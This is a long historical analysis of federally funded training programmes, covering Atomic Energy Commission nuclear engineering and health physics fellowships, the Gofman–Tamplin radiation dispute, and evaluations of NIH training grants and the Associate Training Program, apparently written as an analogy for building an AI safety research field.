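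In 1972, after the Commission had decided to end its special fellowships, the institute wrote to former fellows again. Their first job seemed to determine the rest of their careers. Several who had left the field said they would probably have stayed if they had received an attractive offer when they graduated. Retention therefore depended heavily on whether employers were hiring the year a fellow graduated, which the Commission could not control.

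### After the reactor orders stopped

The hiring did not last. American utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973, the year the fellowships ended, but they later cancelled every reactor they ordered from 1974 through 1979. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 made new orders still less likely.

Undergraduate enrollment in nuclear engineering fell first. The National Research Council found that the number of final-year undergraduates dropped from about 1,150 in 1978 to about 650 in 1988, and the number of master's students from about 1,050 to about 650. Doctoral enrollment held steady at around 600 for most of the 1980s, probably because research grants pay for much doctoral study and so protected it from the fall in reactor orders.

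Departments closed or merged as enrolment fell. The University of Washington and Georgia Tech had both taken the Commission's fellows. Washington closed its department in 1992, and Georgia Tech moved its nuclear programme into its school of mechanical engineering. By the early 2000s American universities were awarding fewer than 200 bachelor's degrees in nuclear engineering a year.

The federal government began to rebuild the field when utilities again talked of new reactors. In 2009 Congress authorised $45 million a year for university nuclear programmes, divided equally between the Department of Energy, its nuclear weapons agency and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors. The regulator's money has paid for scholarships, fellowships and early-career support for new professors. Its graduate fellows owe six months of nuclear-related work for each year of support, which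 they can do at a government agency, a national laboratory, a company or a university. This keeps them in the nuclear field for a time, but they can spend that time designing reactors for a company that the regulator oversees.

Bachelor's degrees passed 600 a year in the 2010s. The recovery began several years before the 2009 programme, so the programme's funding cannot have started it, although it may have helped departments keep growing. New reactors created much less demand for graduates than students might have expected. Only two of the reactors that utilities planned in the 2000s have started up, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, in 2023 and 2024.

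## Fellowships in radiation protection

The Atomic Energy Commission built nuclear weapons, promoted civilian nuclear power and regulated its safety. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984) describes how the first two duties influenced the third. The Commission also paid to train health physicists, who protect people from radiation. Of the historical cases, health physics is the closest to a government-trained safety field, because the agency that created the hazard also chose and paid many of the people who would control it. The parallel with AI is imperfect, since private companies build the most capable models.

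According to *The Origins of the Health Physics Society* (Kathren and Tarr, 1974), health physics began with eight people at the University of Chicago in 1942. In 1944 the Oak Ridge laboratory started training more health physicists for the plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State. By about 1949 the United States had roughly 375 professional health physicists, working in the Atomic Energy Commission's plants and laboratories and at other clinical and experimental stations.

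### Rochester, Vanderbilt and the laboratories

The Commission's fellowships in radiation protection, which it called radiological physics, took their lasting form in 1950–51, with places for 40 fellows. Half studied at the University of Rochester and then spent three months at Brookhaven National Laboratory, and the other half studied at Vanderbilt University and then worked at Oak Ridge. By 1953 fellows could also study at the University of Washington and train at Hanford. The Commission then planned for about 75 fellows a year, one for every five health physicists working in 1949.

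For 1952–53, an unmarried fellow received $1,500 and one with a wife and two children received $2,500, according to Physics Today's *Radiological Physics* (1952). The Oak Ridge institute that ran the fellowships also paid tuition. Fellows had to be American citizens and needed security clearance, so the government could turn away people it distrusted before they began training.

Vanderbilt emphasised the physical sciences and Rochester the biological ones. Pollard and colleagues report that the fellowship board later specified more of the first-year courses, and that 18 universities eventually offered programmes the Commission accepted. Some of these universities could keep fellows for a doctorate. From 1960 to 1967 the Commission ran a separate scheme for people who had worked as health physicists for at least two years, because many of them had never formally studied the subject.

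Besides its small scheme in industrial hygiene, the Commission trained doctors to look after workers in its plants. Eight physicians had accepted fellowships in industrial medicine by April 1951, according to the Commission's *Monthly Status Report, April, 1951* (1951). They took a year of academic training and could then spend a second year in a plant.

Most health physics fellows stayed in the field. In 1971 the Oak Ridge institute wrote to 882 former fellows and 823 replied, of whom 82% were working in health physics or studying it further. The rate for the Commission's nuclear engineering fellows was almost the same. Among the health physics fellows, it was 93% for the 260 in government jobs and 77% for the 150 in industry. Only six worked for the Commission itself, but contractors ran its laboratories, and the institute probably put fellows who worked there in other categories.

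Unusually, there was also a rough comparison group. The Health Physics Society, the profession's main association, set up a board to certify practitioners by examination. By 1970 about 85% of the candidates whose graduate study the Commission had funded had passed, compared with about half of those who had at least a year of graduate school and other funding. Some of the gap must be a selection effect, since fellows had won a competitive award. The examination may also have favoured them, because people from the Commission's programme had founded the society.

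### Why workers' doses came first

The Commission could influence the young profession's agenda at several points. It chose the fellows' first-year courses and gave them practical training in its own laboratories, where they learned to measure and limit employees' radiation exposure. At least 14 of the 36 people who served on the fellowship board came from the Commission or its laboratories. Only two came from other government bodies concerned with health or radiation control, the National Institutes of Health and New York's Office of Radiation Control.

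Former fellows then helped organise the profession. In June 1955 health physicists met at Ohio State University for the first scientific conference on their subject. Three of its eight sessions dealt with dosimetry, the measurement of radiation doses. The others covered air sampling, waste disposal, legislation, professional organisations and general papers. After a dinner for fellowship alumni, the group voted 180 to 15 to form a society. Most of its interim board had trained at Oak Ridge, and 11 of the 13 members of its first permanent board came from the Commission or its projects and laboratories.

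The society's first annual meeting, in 1956, included a paper on protecting animals in veterinary work but none on protecting hospital patients. Kathren and Tarr explain that most members worked in the Commission's laboratories and had little interest in medicine, and that other organisations seemed a better place for such papers. Congress heard in 1962 that medical schools taught their students an average of only 4.4 hours of radiation safety, according to *Radiation Standards, Including Fallout*.

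A health physicist in a plutonium plant could do excellent work without asking what very small doses did to the public. Suppose a small dose raises a person's chance of dying of cancer by one in 10,000. Among 5,000 workers it would cause half a death on average, which nobody could detect among the hundreds of cancer deaths expected anyway. Across 200 million people it would cause 20,000 deaths. To measure a risk that small, researchers need large populations, death records and decades of follow-up. A fellowship made up of a year at Vanderbilt and a summer at Oak Ridge included none of these.

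This evidence is suggestive but thin. Conference programmes show what members wanted to discuss in public, and the session on waste presumably dealt partly with risks to people outside the plants. As with the nuclear engineering fellows, theses would be a better test, and here students supported by the Public Health Service could be the comparison group. The Service was a second major funder by the early 1960s, and Congress heard that its support had given the training of specialists a "great impetus". The Bureau of Radiological Health's *University curriculums and fellowships in radiological health* (1970) ran to 86 pages. If students with Public Health Service money more often studied patients or the general public, the choice of funder probably mattered.

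### Who studied fallout and low doses

The Commission did pay for research on low doses and public exposure. Around 1949 it was supporting experiments on fruit flies to see how harmful genes build up under long exposure to radiation, and it had approved a similar project on mice. Its Division of Biology and Medicine sponsored this research and, until 1962, the health physics fellowships.

The Commission expanded its work on fallout after the public complained. In 1962 fallout from tests in Nevada put radioactive iodine into milk in Utah. John Foster, who directed the Commission's weapons laboratory at Livermore in California, then asked John Gofman to build a biomedical division there. In the Department of Energy's *Oral History of Dr. John W. Gofman, M.D., Ph.D* (1995), Gofman recalled Foster telling him that some commissioners hoped biomedical advice would keep them from being caught out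 again. The new division had a budget of about $3.5 million a year and grew to 125 to 150 people, who studied where radioactive material went in the body and what it did there.

Some of the most important findings about radiation and cancer came from people with no connection to the fellowships. In Britain, Alice Stewart reported in 1956 and 1958 that children whose mothers had X-rays during pregnancy were more likely to develop cancer. In 1965 Ian McKenzie, a doctor in Nova Scotia, published a study of women with tuberculosis who had had repeated lung X-rays. By Gofman's account, their rate of breast cancer was 15 to 20 times that of similar patients who had not had the repeated X-rays. Researchers following the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki looked for extra breast cancers only after this study, and they found them.

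### The dispute with Gofman and Tamplin

Gofman wasn't a natural opponent of the Commission. He had helped isolate the first milligram of plutonium, supported nuclear weapons, and said publicly in 1957 that nobody had proved any harm from bomb tests. When he took the Livermore job, he warned the commissioners that he would not keep quiet about risks to the public. The chairman, Glenn Seaborg, who had supervised his doctorate, replied, "Jack, all we want is the truth."

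Gofman said that three months after he arrived, the head of the Division of Biology and Medicine asked him and five others to talk a Commission scientist, Harold Knapp, out of publishing a paper. Knapp had calculated that some people in Utah had received a hundred times more radiation from iodine than the Commission had said was possible. The six checked his work, found it sound and told the division's head that they saw no reason to stop the paper, which Knapp then published.

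In 1969 the physicist Ernest Sternglass estimated that the weapons programme would harm 400,000 children. Gofman's colleague Arthur Tamplin calculated that the number could be no more than about 4,000. Although this result mostly favoured the Commission, officials wanted Tamplin to publish it in a specialist genetics journal rather than in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, where the public would see it.

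Later that year Gofman told a conference of engineers that if everybody in the country received the dose the rules allowed, 16,000 to 32,000 people a year might die. Most people were not receiving that dose, so the figure was not an estimate of actual deaths. He also argued that the risk of cancer was 20 times the official estimates, as he told Mother Earth News.

After the talk the Commission asked to see future papers in advance, and Gofman agreed on condition that nobody censored them. When Tamplin submitted the next one, a Livermore manager crossed out nearly all of it. Tamplin could give the original version only as a private citizen, at his own expense and without the laboratory's typists. Gofman also recalled that Chet Holifield, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, told him that others had tried to hurt the programme: "We got them, and we'll get you."

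In 1972 the Commission stopped paying for 12 of Tamplin's 13 staff, according to The Nation's *John Gofman's Nuclear Courage*. The Commission then threatened to end Gofman's $250,000 in cancer research funding. He asked the National Cancer Institute to replace the money, but it refused, and he went back to the University of California at Berkeley. The Nation describes the refusal as part of a blacklist. That's possible, but the refusal alone doesn't prove it, since funders reject many applications.

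Gofman and Tamplin lost their staff and money but had a lasting effect on radiation rules. Their claims helped prompt a National Academy of Sciences review, whose committee recommended in 1972 that regulators assume cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, with no safe threshold. The Environmental Protection Agency adopted this assumption and extended it to chemicals, though it is still disputed. President Trump has ordered a rewrite of the radiation rules. According to *Nuclear Power Reforms*, critics expect the rewrite to loosen the limits and drop the principle that operators must keep doses as low as reasonably achievable.

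### Karl Morgan's later criticism

Karl Morgan was one of the original eight health physicists and directed health physics at Oak Ridge from 1943 to 1972. Most of his public criticism came late in his career or after it. According to the blog Nuclear Green (2008), he arranged in July 1971 to speak at an international meeting about the dangers of the fast breeder reactor. The blog also warns that Morgan "had some very large axes to grind". After he retired, he testified in more than 150 cases, mostly for people who said radiation had injured them.

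In *Health Physicist Karl Z. Morgan, Ph.D*, a Department of Energy oral history from the 1990s, Morgan said he had fought constant pressure at Oak Ridge to shred records. He was most worried about the readings from film badges, which workers wore to record their exposure. He also said that a Los Alamos researcher who found extra cancers in data from the Denver area had not been allowed to publish.

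Independent research on the Commission's workers had to wait for another source of money. The settlement of a lawsuit over the Three Mile Island accident created a fund that grew to more than $15 million, and Morgan chaired it from 1980 to 1992. About $2 million went to Alice Stewart, who compared workers' badge readings with their death certificates at Oak Ridge, Hanford and other sites. Morgan said it took ten years to get the raw data from the government. He thought the studies showed too much cancer at permitted doses, though as the fund's chairman he was not a neutral judge.

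### Did a single funder silence researchers?

None of the most prominent critics is known to have held one of the fellowships. Gofman earned his doctorate in chemistry and his medical degree before the fellowships existed. He hired his senior staff, including Tamplin, from former students and people he knew, and his account does not link Tamplin to a fellowship. Morgan earned his doctorate in 1934, according to the Nuclear Museum. He helped to train the fellows and sat on the fellowship board from 1962 to 1964.

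The fellowships may have taught students to think about workers and exposure limits rather than the public. Gofman's job security is another possible explanation. He had kept his professorship at Berkeley, and Foster had offered to get him a written promise that he could return to it full time. Few fellows in their first job at a Commission laboratory would have had that protection. The Commission didn't need to punish many people, because young health physicists could see what had happened to Tamplin's team.

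These critics spoke out despite the Commission's money, but it made doing so risky and delayed some of the evidence. The accounts come mainly from the critics themselves, decades later, so the details deserve some caution. They also leave out researchers who gave in, such as those who dropped a paper after a warning. The Commission's control of the badge records may have mattered more than its control of the fellowships, since nobody else could study its workers without those records.

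The profession became less dependent on the Commission. By 1974 only four of the Health Physics Society's 15 board members came from the Commission or its laboratories and projects, and seven came from universities.

### Fewer graduates and fewer programmes

The Commission's health physics fellowships ended in 1973. The Oak Ridge institute that ran them has since changed its name and now manages ORISE, which counts health physics graduates for the federal government. The table draws on two ORISE reports, *Health Physics Enrollments and Degrees Survey, 2008 Data* (2009) and *Health Physics Enrollments and Degrees Survey, 2021* (2023).

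| Year | Bachelor's degrees | Master's degrees | Doctorates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 55 | 115 | 22 |
| 2008 | 73 | 108 | 8 |
| 2021 | 19 | 71 | 10 |
| 2022 | 21 | 52 | 6 |

The number of master's degrees in 2022 was the lowest since the counts began in 1966. Six of the 19 programmes that ORISE surveyed had closed or were closing. Of the 18 universities that took the Commission's fellows in 1971–72, only Purdue reported any health physics degrees in 2022. Vanderbilt University still had a programme around 2010, when it won federal money for four master's students, but it was not among the 19 surveyed. Some universities may teach the subject under another name. Data USA's *Health Physics* lists 227 degrees from public universities alone in 2024, but it probably uses a wider definition, so the figure is not evidence of a recovery.

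The end of the fellowships can't explain most of the decline, because universities still awarded 192 health physics degrees in 1999, 26 years later. A lack of jobs doesn't seem to be the reason either. None of the 114 recent graduates whose plans universities reported to ORISE was still looking for work. Nearly a third went to hospitals and other medical facilities, which the society's founders had largely left to other organisations. Nuclear utilities and the Department of Energy's contractors each hired fewer than 3%.

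## Training grants from the National Institutes of Health

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) had 16,000 trainees in 1969 alone, while the Atomic Energy Commission supported about 1,400 nuclear engineering fellows in 16 years. The Commission chose its fellows and set many of their first-year courses, whereas NIH mostly paid university departments and let them choose the trainees and set the courses. Evaluators have studied NIH's trainees more carefully than those of the Commission or the National Defense Education Act, so NIH's record is the best evidence on what training grants do.

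### How a department wins a grant

NIH is a group of institutes, most of them responsible for a disease or a branch of biology. One or more departments apply for a training grant by proposing a programme in a particular area, such as genetics or research on one disease. Scientists in related fields review the proposal. The institutes' staff and advisers can give higher priority to applications in areas of particular need, according to the White House's *National Institutes of Health*, a 2006 assessment of the agency's research training. The department then picks the trainees, who receive a stipend and help with tuition.

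NIH has the most influence over the subject before it awards a training grant. Its influence weakens later, partly because the money usually runs out long before the student finishes. Among trainees and fellows who earned biomedical doctorates between 1981 and 1992, NIH found that the median length of support was 36 months, while graduate study took an average of 6.5 years. The support typically began in the first three years, when students take most of their courses. A professor's research grant often paid for the thesis work, and the professor's project then probably influenced the topic more than the training grant did.

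### Growth, near-abolition and the payback rule

In 1930, Congress first told NIH to train scientists. The 1937 law that founded the National Cancer Institute set up the first major federal fellowship programme, and a 1946 law authorised grants for training researchers. NIH began with postdoctoral researchers. In the 1950s it extended support to doctoral students and let universities choose trainees without its prior approval. The National Research Council's *Historical Overview* traces the modern training grant to that decision.

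By 1971, NIH training grants and fellowships helped support 37.5% of full-time US graduate students in the medical sciences and 21% in the life sciences. NIH began phasing out its doctoral fellowships in 1970, according to the National Academies. After that, a doctoral student who wanted NIH training money usually had to join a department that held a grant.

President Nixon's budget for 1974 would have ended all new training grants and fellowships. Congress responded with the National Research Service Award Act of 1974, which continued the training, but only for future researchers. NIH had earlier also paid to train doctors in medical specialties. Congress limited the awards to subjects "for which there is a need for personnel" and required NIH to ask the National Academies how many people to train.

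Recipients also had to pay back their support through service, month for month, in research, teaching or related work. A student with three years of support owed three years of such work. Congress dropped this payback rule for doctoral trainees in 1993 but kept it for postdoctoral researchers, as NIH's *An Overview of the NRSA Predoctoral Training Programs and Their Evaluation* (2001) describes. (NRSA stands for National Research Service Award.)

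The 2006 White House assessment reported that 98% of the obligation had been met through service, and it credited the rule with helping to keep people in research. The 98% figure is weak evidence that the rule affected careers, because anyone who became a professor or a laboratory scientist met the obligation by doing that job, and most people who complete a research doctorate want a job of that kind. The 1993 repeal made it possible to compare earlier trainees with later doctoral trainees, who owed nothing, but NIH's two large evaluations, published in 2001 and 2006, cover only people who earned their doctorates or received their support by 1992.

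### Deciding which fields needed people

Between 1975 and 1989, committees of the National Research Council wrote nine reports on the need for researchers. In 1976 the committee found that most biomedical and behavioural fields had plenty of PhDs, and it recommended a modest cut in the number of federally supported doctoral students. A year later, a survey showed that more than 40% of biomedical postdoctoral researchers had stayed in temporary posts because they could not find suitable jobs, and the committee recommended a further 10% cut. It exempted biostatistics and epidemiology, whose graduates were finding jobs and which seemed to be attracting people from neighbouring fields such as statistics.

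NIH followed some of the committees' advice. In the behavioural sciences, doctoral students' share of its training places fell from 76% in the late 1970s to about 48% in 1983, because the committees had recommended more postdoctoral training. By 1993 newer forecasts had helped to raise the share to 65%. Officials could clearly change whom they trained, but the forecasts reversed within about 15 years, and a doctorate in these fields took eight years on average.

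The need test was also loose. Roughly half of the trainees and fellows who finished between 1981 and 1992 had support from the National Institute of General Medical Sciences, which funds basic research rather than work on a particular disease. About two-thirds of them earned their degrees in the basic biomedical sciences. This range was much narrower than the 80 languages eligible under Title VI, but it still covered most of laboratory biology.

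The test also did not apply to students on research grants. If NIH cut a department's training places because the country had too many biochemists, professors there could still hire biochemistry students as research assistants.

### Genetics and biostatistics

Genetics is the National Research Council's best example of how training grants changed teaching. In many universities, plant geneticists worked in the botany department, animal geneticists in zoology, insect geneticists in entomology, bacterial geneticists in microbiology and medical geneticists in the medical school. A committee reported in 1978 that universities had used training grants to bring these people together in joint programmes. They also used the money to hire permanent or visiting teachers for subjects that their own staff could not teach, and to buy equipment that students needed for their training.

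A student in such a programme would probably have learned a broader kind of genetics than one who stayed in the botany department. But the committee did not compare universities with and without grants, and some might have started joint programmes without the grants as the subject advanced. The geneticists were already at these universities, so at most the grants brought scattered specialists together in a coherent doctoral programme.

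Biostatistics, the use of statistics in medicine and biology, had a similar history. The Public Health Service, NIH's parent agency, created a Division of Statistical Methods, headed by Harold Dorn, to support NIH's research. Ellenberg, Gail and Geller write that biostatistics became recognized as a discipline at NIH in 1946–48, before the agency made any training grants in it. In 1949, the University of North Carolina appointed Bernard Greenberg as the first member of a new biostatistics department.

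In 1953 the National Heart Institute gave the university one of NIH's first training grants, which paid for students, postdoctoral researchers, staff and visiting professors. According to the UNC School of Public Health's *A place for rigor* (2008), such grants came about partly because NIH had asked Greenberg for help. The department, which existed before the grant, may therefore have influenced the program that paid for its growth.

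NIH's research grants also helped create demand for the biostatisticians it trained. Universities wanted them to analyse data for NIH-funded research, and some of those they hired had trained at NIH on in-house fellowships, according to an NIH history of Dorn's group. By the 1960s the group was contributing to studies throughout the country. Title VI, by contrast, produced language specialists whom few federal agencies wanted to employ. This evidence does not show how much of the growth in biostatistics came from training grants.

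NIH later used training grants to influence what biostatisticians learned. It offered money for doctoral programmes that would combine statistical theory with basic biology, including genetics and molecular biology. This steered training more directly than paying for more students, because a department had to change its teaching to qualify.

Peer review limits how well training grants can start new fields, because reviewers tend to favour departments that are already strong. Eight in ten biomedical trainees and fellows who finished between 1981 and 1992 earned their doctorates at universities in the top quarter of the national rankings. The National Defense Education Act, by contrast, reserved its graduate fellowships for new or expanded programmes.

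NIH has done little to measure how training grants affect departments. Its 2001 evaluation left out these effects for lack of data and could cite only a handful of earlier studies, including a 1978 survey of departments with and without grants and a 1981 report on two departments that had lost their grants.

### The 2001 study of doctoral trainees

In an evaluation for NIH, Georgine Pion followed people who earned doctorates between 1981 and 1992 after at least nine months of NRSA support. Most had been on training grants, and a few had held individual fellowships. She compared the 12,441 in the biomedical sciences with 15,992 PhDs from the same departments who had received little or no such support, and with 15,037 from departments without training grants.

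The same-department group is the more useful comparison because those students had met the same admission standards, taken many of the same courses and worked with the same professors. People from departments without grants differed in all these ways, and few had attended top-ranked universities.

Pion then used regression, a statistical method, to compare people who were alike in other recorded respects, such as their field and their university's reputation. The last column of the table shows whether NIH support still helped explain the gap after this adjustment.

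| Biomedical PhDs | NRSA trainees and fellows | Same departments | Departments without grants | Did NIH support still matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average years to doctorate | 6.5 | 6.9 | 7.0 | Yes, slightly |
| Went on to postdoctoral training | 77.9% | 59.9% | 47.6% | Yes |
| In a research career in 1995 | 87.2% | 77.2% | 72.3% | No |
| In a tenure-line academic post | 39.3% | 29.1% | 32.0% | No |
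| Applied for an NIH or NSF research grant | 46.3% | 35.0% | 26.3% | No |
| Won a grant, among those who applied | 66.8% | 55.0% | 47.0% | Only against the same departments |
| Average journal articles, 1981–82 PhDs | 12.8 | 9.7 | 8.9 | No |

The advantage suggested by the most impressive retention figure, the 87% in research careers, disappears after adjusting for postdoctoral training and time taken to finish the doctorate. People who had done postdoctoral training and finished quickly were more likely to have research jobs, regardless of who had paid for their studies.

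Comparing people with the same postdoctoral training may understate the benefits of the training grants. If a traineeship persuades a student to take a postdoctoral post, and that post leads to a research job, the comparison hides this benefit, as NIH acknowledged. Comparing trainees with other students in the same departments may also understate the benefits, because those students probably took courses and seminars that the grants paid for.

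Other biases may instead make NIH support look more effective than it was. Some departments reportedly gave traineeships to their best students, and no database records how determined a student was to become a scientist. NIH concluded that its trainees had done better than other PhDs, but called the evidence that its support was the cause "less strong".

The most relevant finding on research direction comes from the behavioural sciences, where most researchers do not study health. There, 36% of former trainees and fellows applied for an NIH or NSF research grant, compared with 22% of others from the same departments and 15% of those from departments without training grants. The evaluation suggested that NIH support may have drawn behavioural scientists towards health research. The figures do not establish this, because they include applications to NSF, which mainly funds research on other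 subjects, and the study did not examine what applicants proposed to research.

### The 2006 study of postdoctoral researchers

The next evaluation separated trainees from fellows, who win a national competition with their own research proposals. Mantovani, Look and Wuerker (2006), in *The Career Achievements of National Research Service Award Postdoctoral Trainees and Fellows*, followed people who received support between 1975 and 1992. They compared fellows, trainees and people who had received both kinds of support with unsuccessful fellowship applicants, other postdoctoral researchers and PhDs who had done no postdoctoral work.

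Fellows did better than most other groups at winning NIH's standard research grants. Trainees did no better than unsuccessful fellowship applicants, and on some measures did worse. But trainees published about as much as fellows, and both groups published more than researchers without NIH training awards.

Many unsuccessful applicants had found other postdoctoral posts, often on a professor's research grant, so this result is less poor for training grants than it first appears. Training grants seem to have prepared people for an independent career about as well as the alternatives did. Fellows had finished their doctorates faster than trainees, so they may have been stronger from the start, and their advantage cannot all be credited to the fellowship.

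Physicians who took training grants fared worse than PhDs. According to Sherman in *Evaluation of Research Training and Career Development Programs at NIH*, a 1983 analysis found that physicians who trained longer were more likely to do research later, while the length of training made no difference for PhDs. The director of NIH then urged departments to choose physicians willing to train for at least two years. NIH also trained physicians in its own laboratories through its Associate Training Program.

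### Applicants for postdoctoral fellowships, 1996 to 2008

Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues (2018), in *The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career*, used NIH's records of all applicants for its main postdoctoral fellowship, including those it rejected. Peer reviewers had scored the applications, so the economists could match each fellow with an unsuccessful applicant who had a similar score. Their fullest comparison also matched applicants on institute, review round and personal characteristics such as age and type of degree. They dropped the applications with the worst scores, almost none of which won funding.

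An earlier version of *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training* estimated that a fellowship raised the chance of winning an NIH research grant four or more years later by 6.3 to 8.2 percentage points. The increase was 4.6 to 6.1 points for the R01, the grant that usually marks the start of an independent career. The version published in 2023 lowered the estimates to between 4.0 and 6.3 points for any research grant and between 2.6 and 4.6 points for the R01.

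Among the competitive applicants, 26.6% of fellows and 16.5% of the others later won a research grant, a gap of about 10 percentage points. Roughly half of that gap remained after matching. The result is fairly robust, but the effect shrank to 1.5 points, which could easily be chance, when the economists first balanced the two groups by institute and year and then matched on the review score alone.

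An earlier study by Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren compared applicants just above and below the funding cut-off and found that fellows published 20% more over the next five years. Heggeness and colleagues rejected that method because the cut-off was not firm. They interviewed staff at four institutes and found that institutes also weighed how well a proposal fitted their priorities. About one decision in eight did not follow the order of the scores.

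Their objection is reasonable, but it creates a problem for their own method. Matching works only if the data include every predictor of success that staff used to make the final choices. Those staff had read the full applications, and they favoured subjects that their institute wanted to fund. Researchers in those subjects would have found it easier to win NIH grants later, with or without a fellowship. The true effect may therefore be somewhat smaller than the published estimates.

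The same discretion meant that NIH could steer research through its fellowships. An institute could reject a well-scored proposal on a low-priority subject and fund a weaker one that fitted its plans. Neither version of the study measured whether fellows then stayed with those subjects.

A typical two-year fellowship cost about $120,000, so the 2023 estimates imply that NIH spent $1.9 million to $3 million for each additional scientist who later won one of its research grants. The real cost to the public was lower, because many rejected applicants would have drawn a salary from an NIH research grant instead.

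No study of similar quality covers training grants. NIH scores the department's proposal but not the students who compete for its places, so it has no list of students who narrowly missed a place to compare with trainees. The evidence that NIH training keeps people in research is therefore strongest for individual fellowships, the smaller part of the programme.

### From training grants to research grants

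NIH's training programmes followed their rules more closely than Title VI did, but they came to account for a smaller part of biomedical scientists' training. Training awards fell from about 9% of NIH's research and development budget in 1980 to about 5% in 1993. By 2022, institutional training grants made up 2.3% of the agency's whole budget, according to *Postdoctoral T32 training is correlated with obtaining an academic primarily research faculty position*.

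In 1998, 41% of biomedical graduate students depended mainly on research assistantships and 12% on traineeships. Across all fields, the share on assistantships rose from 22% to 28% from 1980 to 1998, while the share on traineeships fell from 7% to 5%.

As Congress doubled NIH's budget between 1998 and 2003, applications for the agency's main postdoctoral fellowship fell from around 2,100 a year to 1,500 in 2002, probably because research grants were paying for more postdoctoral posts. The annual number of new biomedical PhDs rose by a third between 2000 and 2008, but NIH funded 22% fewer of these fellowships in 2008 than in 1998.

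Congress decided in 1974 that NIH should train people only where the country needed them, yet most students and postdoctoral researchers came to depend on research grants, which had no such requirement. Their numbers rose with the research budget, whether or not there would be jobs for them later. NIH also knew much less about them. Sherman estimated that about twice as many researchers were training on research grants as in formal postdoctoral programmes, and wrote that NIH could not yet follow the careers of those on research grants.

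The shift may not have harmed the students. *Illuminating systematic differences in no job offers for STEM doctoral recipients* reported that biomedical research assistants were more likely than fellows to take research jobs. But the shift made it harder for the government to match training to need.

### What counted as success

In 2006 the White House judged NIH's training by whether former trainees and fellows applied for and won NIH funding. The target was for them to exceed comparison groups by 12% within ten years, and recent cohorts had done so by 12% to 14%. NIH could meet this target largely by selecting people who were already likely to succeed. The measure was also circular, because NIH both selected the trainees and awarded the later funding.

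Among the biomedical trainees and fellows in the 2001 study, 87% were in research careers and 39% were in tenure-line academic posts. About 31% had won an NIH or NSF research grant, an estimate found by multiplying the share who applied by their success rate. A chemist who developed drugs for a company counted as a success only on the first measure.

NIH broadened its idea of successful training to include nonacademic careers after a working group reported in 2012 that most people with biomedical PhDs ended up outside academia, in industry, government, law and other fields. In 2014 and 2015 the agency gave 17 institutions five-year grants to prepare students and postdoctoral researchers for these careers, according to *Using data to make the case for program resources and sustainability*.

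Counting almost any skilled job as a success was mission drift if the purpose was to produce researchers, as Congress said in 1974. It was also a sensible response to the job market, since universities were training far more people than they could hire as professors. But it also made retention harder to measure, because a high success rate no longer shows whether the training met a shortage.

For those who did want an academic career, training awards became more important. The share of first-time R01 winners who had already held an NIH fellowship or career development award rose steadily from 2000, according to *The increasing importance of fellowships and career development awards*. This was partly because NIH was making more of these awards. But if hiring committees treat an award as a sign of quality, it can help a career even when the training adds little.

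### Fewer awards in 2025 and 2026

NIH spent its full grants budget in the 2025 and 2026 fiscal years, but the number of awards fell from roughly 64,000 in 2024 to just under 58,500 in 2025 and 56,600 in 2026. The number of training and career development awards also fell in both years, according to *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026), a report from the Association of American Medical Colleges.

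The total was smaller partly because NIH paid for more research projects in full at the start instead of a year at a time. In 2025 it committed about $2.1 billion to new and renewed projects this way, more than double the 2024 figure, which left less for other awards. Kim (2026) reported in *Under Trump, NIH funding disruptions have evolved. Here's what the numbers show* that experts thought the steady total budget hid deeper disruption.

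Delayed awards added to the problem. After a government shutdown in the autumn of 2025, NIH had made 54% fewer new and renewed awards by the end of March 2026 than by the same point two years earlier. It had almost caught up by September, but departments decide in the spring how many doctoral students to admit. The AAMC reported that some institutions had already cut graduate enrolment.

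## The Associate Training Program for physicians

NIH paid universities to train most of its researchers, but from 1953 it also brought young doctors to its own campus in Bethesda, Maryland. The Associate Training Program began with about 15 medical graduates. Associates usually arrived after part of their hospital training and spent two years, sometimes three, doing research under an NIH scientist. They could also take evening courses in basic science. By the early 1960s there were three kinds of associate. Clinical associates divided their time between the laboratory and patients at NIH's research hospital, the Clinical Center. Research associates had few patients, and staff associates also learned to administer research.

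*Long-term Effects from Early Exposure to Research* (Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness, 2020) covers careers, publications and grants, as most studies of training programmes do, but it also compares the kind of research the trainees went on to do with the work of finalists who did not join. It is the best available test of whether a government programme can change a field's direction through the people it trains.

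### The doctor draft and the "Yellow Berets"

In 1950, during the Korean War, Congress changed the draft law so that the armed forces could call up physicians separately. The Berry Plan of 1954 let doctors postpone their service during medical school and part of their hospital training. In 1967, as the Vietnam War grew, the government restricted exemptions, and the armed forces then drafted about 6,000 of the 9,000 doctors who graduated each year.

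Doctors could meet their military obligation by serving in the Public Health Service. NIH was part of the Service, so its associates became commissioned officers and their time in Bethesda counted as military service. According to Azoulay and colleagues, recruiters visited medical schools to explain this option. Only about 700 doctors, dentists and other health professionals could serve this way, and NIH was one of the most attractive places to do so.

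In 1963 NIH chose 53 of the programme's 1,464 applicants. About a fifth of eligible male graduates applied that year. By 1971 the share was close to 80%, according to anecdotal accounts that the economists thought plausible but could not check. The programme peaked at 229 associates in 1973. Once the Paris peace accords effectively ended the draft that year, NIH could not fill its places, and by 1976 it had only 108 associates.

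"Yellow Beret" was an insult for draft dodgers, a play on the name of the Green Berets, the US Army's special forces. After the war, former associates used it ironically for themselves. Anthony Fauci, who later directed NIH's infectious disease institute, said he came to NIH because he had no choice. He thought that without the programme he would have served in the Navy and then practised medicine in New York.

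### Comparing finalists

NIH first screened applications on paper, using grades, references and publications, and then invited a small number of candidates to Bethesda, where they tried to match with a laboratory. In 2015 an NIH archivist, Barbara Harkins, found boxes of index cards for the unsuccessful finalists in the National Archives. Historians had long assumed that these records no longer existed.

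Azoulay and colleagues used the cards to trace all 3,075 men who reached the interview stage between 1965 and 1975 and met their criteria. Of these, 1,929 joined the programme and 1,146 did not. They left out 34 women and 22 graduates of foreign medical schools, who might have had different reasons to apply, and lost track of only 13 people. They followed the men's jobs, publications, patents and grants up to about 2017, when the youngest was 65.

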